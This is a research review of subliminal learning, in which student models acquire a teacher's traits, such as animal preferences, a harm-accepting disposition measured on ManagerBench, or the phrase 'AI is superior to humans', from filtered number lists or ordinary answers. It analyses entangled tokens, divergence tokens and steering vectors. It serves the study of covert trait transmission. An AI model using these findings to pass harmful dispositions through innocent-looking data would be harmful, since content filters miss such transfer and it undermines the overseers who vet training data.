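In a control experiment by Li and colleagues, a student whose random starting weights differed from its teacher's learned nothing about digits, and they call shared starting weights a strict prerequisite. Brockers and colleagues show that this claim is too broad. They re-randomized one part of the student at a time and found that sharing some parts matters much more than sharing others.

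The network has hidden layers followed by two heads. The hidden layers turn an image into a vector z of 256 numbers. The class head, a matrix Ω_C with ten rows, turns z into the digit scores. The auxiliary head, Ω_A, has m rows and turns z into m auxiliary outputs. Each head also adds a constant to each output. Training the teacher on digits changes its hidden layers and class head but not its auxiliary head. Training the student on noise changes its hidden layers and auxiliary head but not its class head, so the student is tested with a class head that has never been trained.

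The baseline had ten auxiliary outputs and 60,000 noise images in each of five passes of training, and the researchers averaged their results over 20 seeds. They then varied m and gave parts of the student new random weights:

| Part of the student with new random weights | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Accuracy rises with m and approaches the teacher's |
| First hidden layer, second hidden layer, or both | Accuracy is lower, but transfer returns when m is large enough |
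| Auxiliary head | Transfer is much weaker |
| Class head | Accuracy stays at chance for every m |

A random class head is equally likely to have its ten rows in any order, so the correct digit gets the highest score one time in ten on average, whatever the student's hidden layers have learned. A single student can still score above 20% by luck. The student in the two-weight example whose trait was w₁ + 2w₂ had the same problem, because its weights changed in a useful way but its readout was wrong.

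The student's untrained class head works only because training barely rotates the teacher's class head. At the start, the hidden vectors for different digits are jumbled together, so nothing turns the class head consistently in any direction. Each image's hidden vector does get a consistent push, because moving along the class head's row for the correct digit lowers that image's loss. The vectors therefore come to fit the rows, and the original rows still work for the student.

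The theorem doesn't explain the result for the hidden layers, because the two networks no longer start at the same point. If the student has the teacher's auxiliary head, matching the m auxiliary outputs makes its hidden vector agree with the teacher's along m directions. The teacher has learned to move the hidden vector for each digit along that digit's row of the class head, and some of this movement lies within those m directions. Brockers and colleagues estimate the share at about m/256. With ten auxiliary outputs, the share is only about 4%, which explains why a student with new hidden layers needs many more outputs.

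In the most favourable version, they used 500 auxiliary outputs and a million noise images in each of the five passes. They froze the teacher's class head and the student's auxiliary head, so both heads stayed the same in teacher and student throughout. The student's hidden layers started from random weights unrelated to the teacher's. The student reached 96.82% accuracy, compared with 96.86% for the teacher.

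This number is less surprising given that 500 readouts of a vector of 256 numbers are in general enough to determine the whole vector. In effect, the student learned to copy the teacher's entire hidden representation, and it already had the teacher's class head to interpret it. It is still surprising that the copy also holds for real digits, since the student learned it only on noise.

The student's hidden layers need not match the teacher's, even in design. Transfer still occurred when the student had one more or one fewer hidden layer than the teacher, and when it was a convolutional network with about as many weights as the teacher. For the convolutional student, the researchers used noise with some spatial structure, because independent random pixels do not reliably activate a convolutional network's features. The width of the student's first hidden layer mattered more. Narrow students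 could not reproduce the teacher's outputs, while very wide ones fitted the noise images they were trained on and mostly failed to generalize. On a harder dataset that includes letters, the students' accuracy fell much faster than the teacher's as the number of classes grew.

The number of auxiliary outputs and the number of noise images both limit the transfer, and adding more of one only partly makes up for having too few of the other. With a shared start and a single auxiliary output, more noise images raised accuracy to about 83%, after which it declined. With only 1,000 noise images per pass, more auxiliary outputs raised accuracy to at most about 29%. Li and colleagues found a similar levelling off in their smaller network, between five and ten outputs.

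Brockers and colleagues also tested how closely the heads must match, by adding random noise of strength δ to the student's copy of one head. For the auxiliary head, their theory puts an upper limit on how well the student's first updates can align with the teacher's. As the noise grows, the alignment falls at least as fast as

1 / √(1 + r²), with r = δ√(d/β)

where d is here the length of the hidden vector and β is the typical squared length of a row of the auxiliary head. The formula is an approximation for small δ. It does not contain m, so adding more auxiliary outputs with the same distortion does not help. Training can partly repair the auxiliary head, provided that the hidden layers still resemble the teacher's. It never repairs the class head, which gets no training. Small errors in the class head do little harm, however, because accuracy depends only on which score is highest.

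Even a student that starts out identical to its teacher can fail to learn from it. When the researchers made the last hidden layer of both networks very wide, the teacher stayed accurate but the student's accuracy collapsed. The main cause was random drift in the student's auxiliary head during training, and freezing that head greatly slowed the decline.

These results fit the control by Li and colleagues if their student with different starting weights also had different heads, as it normally would after a fresh random start. In the digit network, then, a student needs a class head close to the teacher's. It also needs either similar starting weights in its hidden layers or a matching auxiliary head, and it does best with both.

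### From digits to language models

A language model has one matrix, rather than a separate auxiliary head, that turns the last hidden vector into scores for every token, including numbers and animal names. Brockers and colleagues suggest that the rows for tokens in the training data could act as the auxiliary head, and the rows for tokens that express the trait could act as the class head. Copies of the same base model share all of these rows. Models of the same family may have similar rows, in which case differences in their hidden layers would not prevent the transfer. Brockers and colleagues did not test this, and they leave open what happens between families that divide text into different tokens. Evidence about separately initialized language models has to come from experiments on language models.

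Li and colleagues did try two of their ideas on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a teacher that favoured cats. In one experiment, the student learned to match the teacher's hidden vector at a randomly chosen subset of its 3,584 positions. The teacher named cats in 90.1% of its answers, and a model without the preference did so in about 3%. The student reached about 88% with 500 positions, 50% to 63% with between two and five, and only 6% with one. A few positions were thus enough to pass on much of the preference, as a few auxiliary outputs were in the digit network. However, this student trained on internal activations, which carry far more information than the text in an ordinary experiment.

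The other experiment used text and varied the prompts that the teacher answered. Students named cats in 90.8% of their answers when their teacher had continued random numbers, 63.1% when it had answered random gibberish, and 34.3% when it had answered medical questions. Li and colleagues interpret this as the same advantage that noise had over images of digits. The ordering fits their prediction, but medical answers also differ from lists of numbers in other ways. For example, a teacher answering a medical question has much less freedom in choosing its next token.

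## What in the data carries the signal

The theorem about shared starting weights holds for any output the student imitates, so it doesn't help to locate the part of a number list that passes on a love of owls. The lists must still differ somehow from those of a teacher with no favourite animal. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure the difference with a quantity they call the preference gap. For a response r to a request p, it is

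G(r) = log P(r | owl prompt, p) − log P(r | neutral prompt, p)

Both probabilities come from the same model, and Liu and colleagues average the second term over several neutral prompts. The log-probability of a list is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each token raises or lowers the gap. The gap can be negative for a single list, but its average over everything the owl-loving teacher writes equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's output with the owl prompt and its output with a neutral one. This divergence is above zero whenever the owl prompt changes the output at all.

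Even a tiny gap can be enough, because gaps add up across lists. If the gap averages 0.01 per list and varies roughly like a normal distribution, someone who knew both sets of probabilities exactly could tell which teacher wrote a given list only about 53% of the time. Over 10,000 lists, though, the total would average 100, which would make the owl-loving teacher the more likely source by a factor of around e¹⁰⁰. This may be why the classifier that van der Weijden and colleagues trained on single lists did little better than guessing, even though their students changed a great deal.

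To test whether the gap affects learning, Liu and colleagues sorted lists by their gap per token into six groups of 10,000 and trained a student on each. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, students trained on the groups with large gaps preferred owls much more strongly than those trained on the groups with small gaps. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only the group with the largest gaps stood out, and sorting made little difference when the trait was a tendency to give malicious answers. The gap also doesn't explain why an instruction about owls changes a model's choice of numbers.

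### Entangled tokens

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed an early answer based on the last step of the model's computation. The model gets the score of token i from its final hidden vector h as

z_i = w_i · h

where w_i is that token's row in the output matrix. The hidden vector has a few thousand entries and the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the rows cannot all be at right angles to one another. This limitation is the softmax bottleneck. If h moves a small distance ε along the row for "owl", the score of any other token j changes by ε w_j · w_owl. Zur and colleagues call two tokens entangled when raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other.

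One hypothesis is that the teacher's prompt makes "owl" slightly more probable everywhere, even in the middle of a list of numbers. Numbers entangled with "owl" also become more probable, so the teacher writes them more often. The student learns to predict those numbers more often, which raises the probability of "owl" too.

To find the entangled numbers, the researchers told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love owls, asked for its favourite animal, and checked which number was the most probable among the answers it could have given instead of "owl". One such number was 087. They then told the model that it loved the number 087 and asked about animals. "Owl", which had a probability of 1% without this prompt, became one of the five most likely answers. With the number 23, the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. Prompting with a number worked for 12 of 18 animals, whereas subliminal learning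 had worked for seven of them in the original experiments. Both methods worked for bears, cats and penguins, and both failed for bulls, dogs and lions.

The effect of 23 on cats is indirect evidence about training, because a number in the prompt affects the model through all its layers, while the hypothesis is about overlap between rows of the output matrix. Zur and colleagues therefore looked at the data from the original experiments. For most animals, the entangled numbers were more common in that animal's lists than in other animals' lists, often by enough to identify the animal. The method failed for elephants and some other animals, and preferences for those animals also transferred poorly.

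Entangled numbers usually have low probabilities, so restricting the teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, to tokens with a probability above 5% should exclude most of them. With this restriction, the student's rate of naming owls fell from 60% to about 28%. Low-probability tokens therefore seem to matter, but more than a quarter of the answers were still "owl". The threshold also excludes improbable tokens that are not entangled, so the decrease is not clear evidence for entanglement.

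In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Simon Schrodi, Elias Kempf and colleagues challenged the explanation based on entangled tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, they found that transfer doesn't require the softmax bottleneck, or random sampling that leaks the teacher's small probabilities. Olly Britton's notes on the 2025 paper mention two tests. In one, the teacher always wrote its most probable token, so a number that had become only slightly more likely would not appear. In the other, the researchers discarded lists that contained entangled tokens.

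Nief and colleagues provide some independent evidence on sampling by varying the teacher's temperature. A preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always output its most probable token, while a preference for eagles transferred better at higher temperatures. Improbable numbers may therefore help in some cases, but the transfer of the cat preference does not depend on them.

Entanglement seems able to carry a simpler kind of trait. Madl studied traits tied to a single token, such as the word "seven", and left that token out of the student's training loss. The scores of other tokens rose more if their rows in the output matrix were similar to the row for "seven" (rank correlation 0.44). Adding probability only to tokens with similar rows also installed the trait. Removing the overlap between the student's row for "seven" and the rows closest to it stopped the trait from passing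 this way, although the student could still learn the word from direct training.

These findings are compatible with the rebuttal. A student can acquire a bias toward a word through that word's neighbours in the output matrix, and can also acquire a love of owls from lists without the numbers most entangled with "owl". But removing those numbers doesn't rule out a contribution from many weaker overlaps, since almost every number's row overlaps a little with the row for "owl".

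### Divergence tokens

Schrodi and colleagues looked for the signal in particular positions in the text. At most points in a list, teachers with different favourite animals would write the same thing. They would agree on the comma after a number, for example. A divergence token is a position where they would not agree. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, use a definition that requires only the two teachers, A and B, and a text x that A wrote:

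argmax P_A(· | x_<t) = x_t and argmax P_B(· | x_<t) ≠ x_t

Here x_<t is the text before position t, and argmax gives the most probable next token. The token at t is a divergence token if it is A's top choice but not B's.

Experimenters can test how much divergence tokens matter by masking them, which means leaving them in the text but out of the training loss. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues found that masking these tokens eliminates the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* describes the finding less strongly, saying that a small fraction of tokens supplies most of the signal.

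Tang and Yen tested the idea on much more ordinary data. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people when that would help it meet an operational goal, and another copy to avoid the harm. These two copies served as teachers and answered the same science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept only the correct answers and used them to train students built on other base models. They then tested the students on ManagerBench, a set of scenarios in which a model must choose between its goal and someone's safety.

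Divergence tokens made up about 2% of the training text, or roughly 11 per answer. As a control, the researchers masked the same number of randomly chosen positions where the teachers agreed. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between how often the two teachers' students avoided harm.

| Positions masked | Qwen2.5-7B students | Granite-4.1-8B students |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 23.5 |
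| Random | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 | 9.5 |

Compared with random masking, masking the divergence tokens removed 64% of the difference in Granite and 28% in Qwen, though these tokens made up only 2% of the text. The students' accuracy on science questions hardly changed. But the remaining difference was statistically significant in both models, so divergence tokens were not the only carrier of the signal here.

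The divergence tokens themselves reveal little about the teachers' traits, so a filter for words about safety or danger would find nothing to remove. "How" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and in none of its appearances in the harm-avoiding teacher's. "Hold" showed the opposite pattern. The harm-avoiding teacher's most frequent divergence token was "the", and function words like it accounted for half of the total.

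*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* (2026) reports a stronger result for a very different trait, a preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking divergence tokens reduced the student's shift toward the letter by a factor of four, which left it indistinguishable from noise. The geometry of token entanglement also predicted which letters would transfer most strongly. Both findings can hold in the same model because divergence tokens are the places in the text where teachers make different choices, and entanglement may be why those choices differ.

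The definition also misses differences in how probable the teachers' top choices are. If a number is the most likely choice for two teachers, but one gives it a probability of 30% and the other 20%, the position doesn't count as a divergence token. Text sampled from the two teachers would still contain that number at different rates, and the position would contribute to the preference gap. This could account for some of the transfer that remains after masking.

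### Number frequencies

The same number can be a divergence token in some lists and not in others, depending on context. Tang and colleagues tested how much of the signal would remain without context. They made lists of randomly drawn numbers that matched only how often the teacher began with each number. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia-160M, which is the best evidence that part of the signal can come simply from some numbers appearing too often.

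In a further test, the student evidently responded to the particular numbers that its teacher overused, not just to repetition. The researchers kept the same set of probabilities but randomly reassigned them among numbers with the same number of digits, so the new lists were just as repetitive but repeated different numbers. Transfer fell nearly to the control level in five of six comparisons.

These results seem to contradict the earlier shuffling experiments, since a signal in the number frequencies should have survived shuffling. Tang and colleagues report that shuffling numbers across all of a teacher's responses sharply reduced transfer, both in the original study with GPT-4.1 nano and in Schrodi and colleagues' work with Qwen and Gemma.

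List length may be part of the explanation. The Pythia teachers in the main comparison had learned to stop early, and their completions averaged only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers, which left almost no internal order to destroy. The artificial lists took their lengths from the original model, which lacked the preference, and usually had about ten numbers, so the student also saw the teacher's favourite numbers far more often than in the real lists. When the researchers cut the artificial completions to a single number, closer to the length of the real ones, the share of the dog preference that transferred fell from 62% to 29%. For teachers that averaged 1.5 to 5 numbers per list, the artificial lists kept only 11% of the transfer on average.

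For this trait, then, most of the signal in the finished Pythia model must lie in something other than raw frequency. With one number per completion, the main thing left is that number's relation to the prompt, which contains a list of numbers. Frequencies mattered more earlier in pretraining. At two checkpoints about four-fifths of the way through or later, artificial single-number completions kept around 60% of the transfer.

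List length cannot explain everything. The strongest teachers in OLMo-1B, a somewhat larger model, also wrote mostly one number per completion, yet the same procedure kept only 5% to 36% of an elephant preference across four versions of the model. The version with the strongest transfer from real lists kept the least. Tang and colleagues conclude that models differ in how much of the signal lies in frequencies and how much in the structure of the sequence. That seems right, and it makes results from Pythia a poor guide to larger assistants.

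Training on the original model's numbers can also dilute the frequency signal. Completions that began with one artificial number and continued with the original model's numbers transferred less than the artificial number alone, because training on those added numbers moved the student back toward the original model's habits.

All of this applies to hard labels. Soft-label distillation has a much more direct carrier. A teacher with a preference for bears gives "bear" a higher probability even when the context doesn't mention animals, and the student learns to match that probability. Tang and colleagues trained Pythia students on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. When they excluded 43 tokens for animal names from the loss, transfer fell drastically but stayed above the control level. Some of the other tokens may have been related to bears, so it is unclear how much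 of the remaining transfer came from unrelated words.

### Noise and superposition

Even an exact list of the overused numbers would not explain why a love of owls favours those numbers over others. The link might be semantic, meaning that the model learned it from real associations in its training data. It might instead be an accident of the weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, by Hadley and Gultepe, argues for accident and tests the argument by making the weights more accidental. For every weight matrix W that they altered, they set

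W ← W + σ std(W) ε

where std(W) is the standard deviation of the matrix's entries and ε is a matrix of random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. They used σ = 0.10 for Gemma 2B and σ = 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest noise at which the models could still follow instructions. In Llama they had to leave the attention weights alone. The same noisy model then served as both teacher and student.

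Adding noise made transfer stronger, by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama, across ten random seeds. This would be expected if transfer depends on accidental connections, because noise should create more of them, and the teacher and student would share them. If transfer depended on real associations, noise should have blurred them and made transfer weaker.

This is good evidence that real associations do not fully explain the effect, since damaging them should have reduced it. It is weaker evidence about models without added noise, because new accidental connections can carry a trait even if the original ones did not. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that they have not shown that noise drives the effect in the original models.

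Another possible explanation is that noise might make a model easier to change, so that any fine-tuning has a larger effect on its answers. The researchers compared each noisy student with the noisy model before training. A noisy control student trained on neutral numbers would be a better comparison. Giving the teacher and student different noise would be more informative still, since this should weaken transfer if the accidental connections matter because the two models share them. The researchers mention this variant but did not run it.

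One source of accidental connections is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Entanglement in the output matrix is a special case of superposition. *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition*, a work-in-progress post from 2025, suggests that features for certain numbers overlap with features for liking an animal, at any layer.

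The post tests this in a toy network that has to reproduce 20 input features using only five hidden dimensions. The network learns only five features when many are active at once, but when active features are rare, it fits in more by representing them at overlapping angles, which is called superposition. The student was trained to copy the teacher's outputs, with one feature left out of its loss. It did not learn the missing feature without superposition, but it completely recovered the teacher's representation of that feature when features were very rare. In a harder version, the student trained only on extra outputs that were not used in the teacher's training, and it recovered 30% to 50% of the teacher's representation.

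These networks are tiny, and making features rarer changes the training data as well as the amount of superposition. The evidence from a real model, Gemma 2 9B, is mixed. Numbers from animal-loving teachers activated features that ordinary numbers did not, and a simple classifier could tell the two kinds of activation apart. But these features were no more likely to be related to animals than those in the control data. We would expect this result if features overlapped by accident, but also if these features had nothing to do with the transfer.

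### Random numbers without a teacher

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher. They took about 20,000 requests to continue a list and had a program fill in the replies with random numbers between 0 and 999, all equally likely, so the lists could not reflect a love of any animal. They then chose which numbers the student would learn from.

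They first trained a student on all the random numbers. At that student's weights, they gave each number in the data a score,

score = g_number · g_elephant

Here g_number is the gradient of the loss for predicting that number, and g_elephant is the normalized gradient of the loss for naming an elephant as the favourite animal, minus the average of the normalized gradients for 16 other animals. A positive score means that a small training step on the number should also make "elephant" a more likely answer. The score is the same kind of inner product that Kitkana and Arora used to compare training on noise with classifying digits. The researchers then trained new students on the same lists, masking some numbers according to their scores.

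Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct originally named elephants in 17% of its answers. When the 27% of numbers least favourable to elephants were masked during training, it named them in 80%. The figure for cats rose from 2% to 54%, and for wolves from 4% to 45%. Animals that the model rarely chose initially, such as snakes and dragons, reached only 6% to 8%. Masking the numbers most favourable to an animal reduced its rate to almost zero, while masking at random had little effect.

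Divergence tokens are a small part of ordinary training text, but at least in Long and Paulo's lists of numbers, the signal was spread across much of the data. The researchers divided the numbers into ten equal groups by score and masked one group at a time. The rate of naming elephants rose steadily, from 1% when they masked the most favourable group to 50% when they masked the most opposed. The extreme groups had the largest effects, but the groups between them mattered too.

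For a given student, learning to predict almost any number makes it slightly more or less likely to favor elephants in its answers. In evenly random lists, these effects roughly cancel. The experiment suggests that a teacher can upset this balance by writing some numbers too often, and a researcher can do so by masking some of them. Aden-Ali and colleagues had already passed on preferences by selecting examples from ordinary text.

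The analogy is limited because Long and Paulo picked the numbers using the student's own gradients and with a particular animal in mind, while a teacher writing lists does neither. Their results also depended on when in training they measured the gradients. When they used scores from the model before any training, masking the most opposed numbers raised the elephant rate only to between 25% and 28%. They describe the work as preliminary and say they are unsure why the method works.

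The most effective numbers differed from one model to another, even between models that had the same training recipe but different random seeds or a different order of data. This makes a fixed code, in which certain numbers stand for elephants, look very unlikely.

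## What changes inside the student

The most effective numbers differ from one model to another, so an explanation of subliminal learning has to cover the student as well as the data. Blank and colleagues argue that most of the change in the student is simple. They propose that a system prompt such as "You love cats." affects the teacher much as a steering vector would, by pushing its activations in a fixed direction. As the student learns to predict the teacher's numbers, its weights change to push its own activations in nearly the same direction, even without the prompt. Blank and colleagues call this steering vector distillation.

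### The teacher vector and the student vector

The teacher vector is the prompt's average effect on the base model's residual stream, h. Blank and colleagues measure it over many requests for numbers, x, at the marker that opens the assistant's turn:

v_teacher = mean over x of [ h_base(trait prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x) ]

To measure what training does, they compare the student with the base model, using the neutral prompt for both:

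v_student = mean over x of [ h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x) ]

Neither calculation involves a question about animals, and nothing in the definitions forces the two vectors to be similar. The researchers track their similarity during training with a cosine,

EAS_n = cos(v_teacher, Δh_n)

where Δh_n is the student vector after n training steps. EAS stands for empirical activation similarity, and the reported value is an average over all layers. It rose steadily over the first 1,000 steps for every trait they tested. For a control student, which trained on numbers written under a neutral prompt, it stayed at about 0.1.

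Prompts about loving cats and loving dogs probably have much in common, so a high cosine might reflect only what all such prompts share. To check this, the researchers subtracted the average vector across traits from each teacher and student vector. Afterward, vectors for the same trait were still very similar, while those for different traits typically had a cosine near zero, so the student's shift is specific to its teacher's trait.

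### Adding and removing the vectors

Even a close match could be a side effect of training that has no influence on the student's answers. Blank and colleagues tested for influence by adding or removing each vector, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4b-it:

| Vector | Intervention | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher vector | Add it to the base model, with no trait prompt | Writing the training data | Students acquire the trait |
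| Teacher vector | Remove it from a teacher that has the trait prompt | Writing the training data | Students acquire almost none of the trait |
| Student vector | Add it to the base model | Answering questions | The model shows the trait much more often |
| Student vector | Restore the base model's component in the student | Answering questions | More than half of the trait disappears |

In the last test, the researchers could have set the student's activations along the vector to zero, but that might have produced activations unlike any the model normally has. They instead gave the student the value that the base model has in that direction. With u as the vector scaled to length 1, this replaces the student's activations h with

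h − ((h − h_base) · u) u

Everything at right angles to u stays as it was in the student.

The tests that add a vector are the most informative. Removing a cat-related direction could suppress a student's cat answers even if the student had acquired its preference for cats in some other way, because it might still need that direction to express the preference. It is much harder to find another explanation when a vector measured on requests for numbers makes an untrained model name cats.

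Students of the teacher prompted to like cats named cats in an average of 67.7% of their answers, compared with 2.0% for the base model. When the researchers varied the LoRA settings and used a teacher with only the added vector, students named cats about 20 times as often as the base model.

"A single vector" is a somewhat generous description, because each layer of the residual stream has its own teacher vector and student vector. Blank and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best. For Qwen, they took the teacher vector from layer 23 when adding it and from layer 20 when removing it. They took the student vector from layer 10 but added it at every layer. Adding it did not fully reproduce the trait, removing it did not fully eliminate the trait, and they do not claim that it explains the whole effect.

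The results were similar when the teacher wrote code or paraphrased ordinary text, and when it got its trait from fine-tuning. The fine-tuned teacher was Qwen, trained on 400 questions and answers that expressed a love of cats. Its students named cats in only 19.2% of their answers after nine passes through the data. Adding the student vector to the base model reproduced 58% of that preference, and removing it from the student eliminated over 80%.

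### Why imitation would produce the same vector

The theorem about shared starting weights does not directly cover a prompted teacher. But if the prompt acts like a vector v added to the activations, the same first-order argument applies, with v replacing the teacher's change in weights and J as the matrix of the output's sensitivities to the activations. The change in activations that reduces the student's loss fastest is then JᵀJv, whose component along v is never negative. Imitating any one list therefore tends to push the student's activations along v or not at all. Because v is the same for every list, these pushes add up.

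Training can shift the student's activations only by changing its weights, and the argument does not guarantee that it will find weights that produce the shift. Blank and colleagues did confirm that the gradient has the expected small component. A training step on the cat teacher's numbers pushed the activations slightly further along the teacher vector than a step on ordinary numbers did. They call this explanation preliminary, and they found that whether the small push had any lasting effect depended on the optimizer.

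The teacher vector also helps the base model predict the numbers. Without any prompt, the model's average loss on the cat teacher's lists was 0.727 per token. Adding the vector at half strength, at a single position in the text, lowered the loss to 0.682. The cat prompt lowered it by 0.141, so the vector's improvement was about 32% as large.

The argument does not require v to mean anything, and meaningless vectors do transfer. Blank and colleagues made each teacher by adding to the model either a random vector or one picked at random from a catalogue of the model's internal features. Each teacher wrote 100,000 lists of numbers. Within 1,000 training steps, the cosine between each student's shift and its teacher's vector exceeded 0.5. The students also predicted their teachers' lists better than the base model did.

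A constant shift does not explain every case of subliminal learning. In the digit classifiers, the nearest equivalent of a steering vector is a change in the biases, the constants the network adds to its hidden units. When Blank and colleagues trained a student that could change only its biases, its accuracy on digits stayed near chance. The digit and language model experiments may therefore share the first-order pull toward the teacher but differ in what the student learns from it.

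### Which traits transfer

A student that has learned a vector will show the trait only if the vector affects its answers. This could explain why some animal preferences transfer and others do not. For sixteen animals, Blank and colleagues measured how often steering Qwen with the animal's vector made it name that animal, and how often a student named the animal after ordinary subliminal training. The rank correlation between the two rates was 0.752. Steering never made Qwen name four of the animals, including raccoons and frogs, and preferences for those four did not transfer.

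Peacocks were an exception. Steering often made the model name peacocks, but a student showed no such preference after two passes through the data. After ten passes, it named them about as often as the steered model did. The vector seems to be a better guide to what a student can learn than to how quickly it will learn it.

Steerability, meaning how strongly a vector can produce the trait, also predicted transfer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. A very strong vector makes a model name the animal in answer to any question, including one about its least favourite animal. To rule out this trivial kind of success in these two models, the researchers counted only settings in which the model named the animal in fewer than 10% of its answers to such negative questions.

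The same pattern appeared with styles of speech. Vectors for talking like a pirate or like Shakespeare passed on those styles through numbers. Vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang had produced those styles in the teacher less than 20% of the time. They did not pass the styles on, even though the students' activations shifted along them.

A student may pick up the subject of a teacher's preference more readily than the teacher's attitude toward it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that students trained on numbers represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's subject, whether the teacher loves it, hates it or just thinks about it. The students' written answers do depend on the attitude. Students of an owl-loving teacher named owls as their favourite animal 9% of the time, while students of an owl-hating teacher never did.

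### Meaningful and accidental effects

Adding one vector to a model can change both its answers about animals and the numbers it lists. Suppose that adding the cat vector to model A raises the score of "cat" by 2 when someone asks about animals, because of what the model learned about cats. In a list of numbers, the same vector raises the score of 347 by 0.1 and lowers that of 612 by 0.1, which makes 347 about 22% more likely relative to 612 (e^0.2 ≈ 1.22). These changes to the number scores are meaningless accidents of the model's weights.

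A filter would remove any mention of cats from the teacher's output but leave the extra 347s. A student built on model A can predict those 347s better by shifting its activations along the cat vector. The same shift makes the student more likely to say "cat" when someone later asks it about animals.

Now suppose model B also has a vector that raises the score of "cat" by 2, but with the reverse accidental effects: it lowers 347 and raises 612. A student built on model B would predict model A's numbers worse if it moved along its own cat vector. Training would therefore either push the student away from cats or not affect its preference for them. Blank and colleagues use this difference between models to explain why subliminal learning usually fails when teacher and student have different base models.

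They tested the idea with ten traits (four animals and six emotions) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. They added each model's own vector for a trait and checked whether the model became better at predicting text that it or the other model had written under the trait prompt. The vectors consistently helped a model predict its own numbers. OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, as in the example with model B. Students trained on the other model's numbers also showed no clear increase in preference for cats, dogs or tigers.

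The explanation fits less well with the finding that OLMo's vectors did not help it predict Qwen's unfiltered text either, although that text could express the trait openly. If both models have a vector with the same meaningful effect, OLMo's should have helped there. For two versions of OLMo-3-7B, each version's vectors helped it predict both numbers and unfiltered text from the other, but they helped much more with the unfiltered text.

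### Teachers built from a trained vector

It is easier to check whether a student learns its teacher's vector if the teacher's trait consists of nothing else. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, make such teachers by training a vector v to produce a chosen text y in answer to a set of questions e. The model's weights stay fixed while training minimizes

−mean over e of log P(y | e; v)

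For an owl teacher, e might be "What is your favorite animal?" and y would be "owl". While the teacher writes numbers, the researchers add the vector to the residual stream at every token in a band of layers. They set its strength as high as possible without spoiling the lists. Students then train on 10,000 lists in the usual way. The researchers call this variant subliminal steering.

Steering transferred traits more reliably than prompting. Among the four models tested, prompts produced a meaningful effect only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while steering also worked in models from DeepSeek, Meta and Microsoft. Steered teachers could make a whole phrase, such as "AI is superior to humans", more probable in the student, though it remained fairly improbable.

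Morgulis and Hewitt then compared the students' activations before and after training. The activations had shifted along the teacher's vector, most strongly around the layers where they had steered the teacher. When they began steering at a later layer, the largest shift in the student also moved to a later layer. When they subtracted the vector from the teacher's activations instead of adding it, the student's shift generally reversed. The shift appeared even when the student read an unrelated question, such as one about the capital of Bulgaria.

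They could also recover the vector from the teacher's lists of numbers. They froze the base model and added a new vector that started near zero. Then they trained only that vector, its strength and the range of layers at which it acted, so that the model would better predict the lists. For animals, average cosines between the recovered vectors and the originals ranged from about 0.45 to 0.86, while two random vectors of the size Qwen uses would typically have a cosine of around ±0.02. Recovery varied more for phrases. In Qwen, the cosine was 0.97 for the phrase about AI's superiority but only 0.16 for "Everything is hopeless and the world is going to end".

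This is the clearest evidence that lists of numbers can record a particular direction in a model's activations. But these teachers were built with a single vector, so the result does not show that a prompted teacher's numbers record one too. In preliminary experiments, Morgulis and Hewitt could not recover a vector from a prompted teacher's numbers.

### Prompted and steered teachers compared

Hadley and Gultepe compared prompted and steered teachers, using Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They made each prompted teacher with a prompt about loving an animal, and each steered teacher by adding a vector for the animal at one layer. To compute the vector, they took the activations for the request "Tell me about" followed by the animal's name and subtracted the average for 55 animals.

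Students of both steered and prompted teachers acquired the preference. In students of steered teachers, training had shifted the activations along the teacher's steering vector, and the shift peaked sharply at the layer where the researchers had steered the teacher. Students of prompted teachers showed no such peak, only a slight similarity to the vector just before the output. Yet their preference for cats was at least as strong. In Llama, students of prompted teachers named their teacher's animal almost every time.

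The researchers recognised that a prompted student might have learned a different vector from the one they were looking for, so they froze the base model and trained a single vector on the numbers. Morgulis and Hewitt had used a similar method, but here the vector was trained at one fixed layer. A vector trained on a steered teacher's numbers passed on the preference even more strongly than LoRA did, but one trained on a prompted teacher's numbers did not reliably pass it on.

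Hadley and Gultepe conclude that a student imitates both its teacher's trait and the way the teacher got it. A steered teacher differs from the base model by one vector, so the student can copy the difference with one vector. But a prompt changes the activations at every layer and how much each token draws on earlier ones, so a single vector may not come close to reproducing all of its effects.

The gradients point to the same difference. In Gemma, the average gradient on a steered teacher's numbers clearly resembled that teacher's vector. The resemblance was weaker in Llama. Gradients on a prompted teacher's numbers showed no useful sign of the animal in either model. Blank and colleagues found a small component along the teacher vector when they trained Qwen on a prompted teacher's numbers, but they first subtracted the gradient on ordinary numbers, which could make a weak signal easier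 to see.

Simply reading the numbers seems to have no comparable effect. Hadley and Gultepe found no trace of the animal in the base model's activations when it read a steered teacher's lists. In an earlier experiment, *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* found that a vector built from subliminal data did not resemble one built directly from animal preferences. These results are compatible with vector distillation, which concerns how a model changes when it learns to predict the lists.

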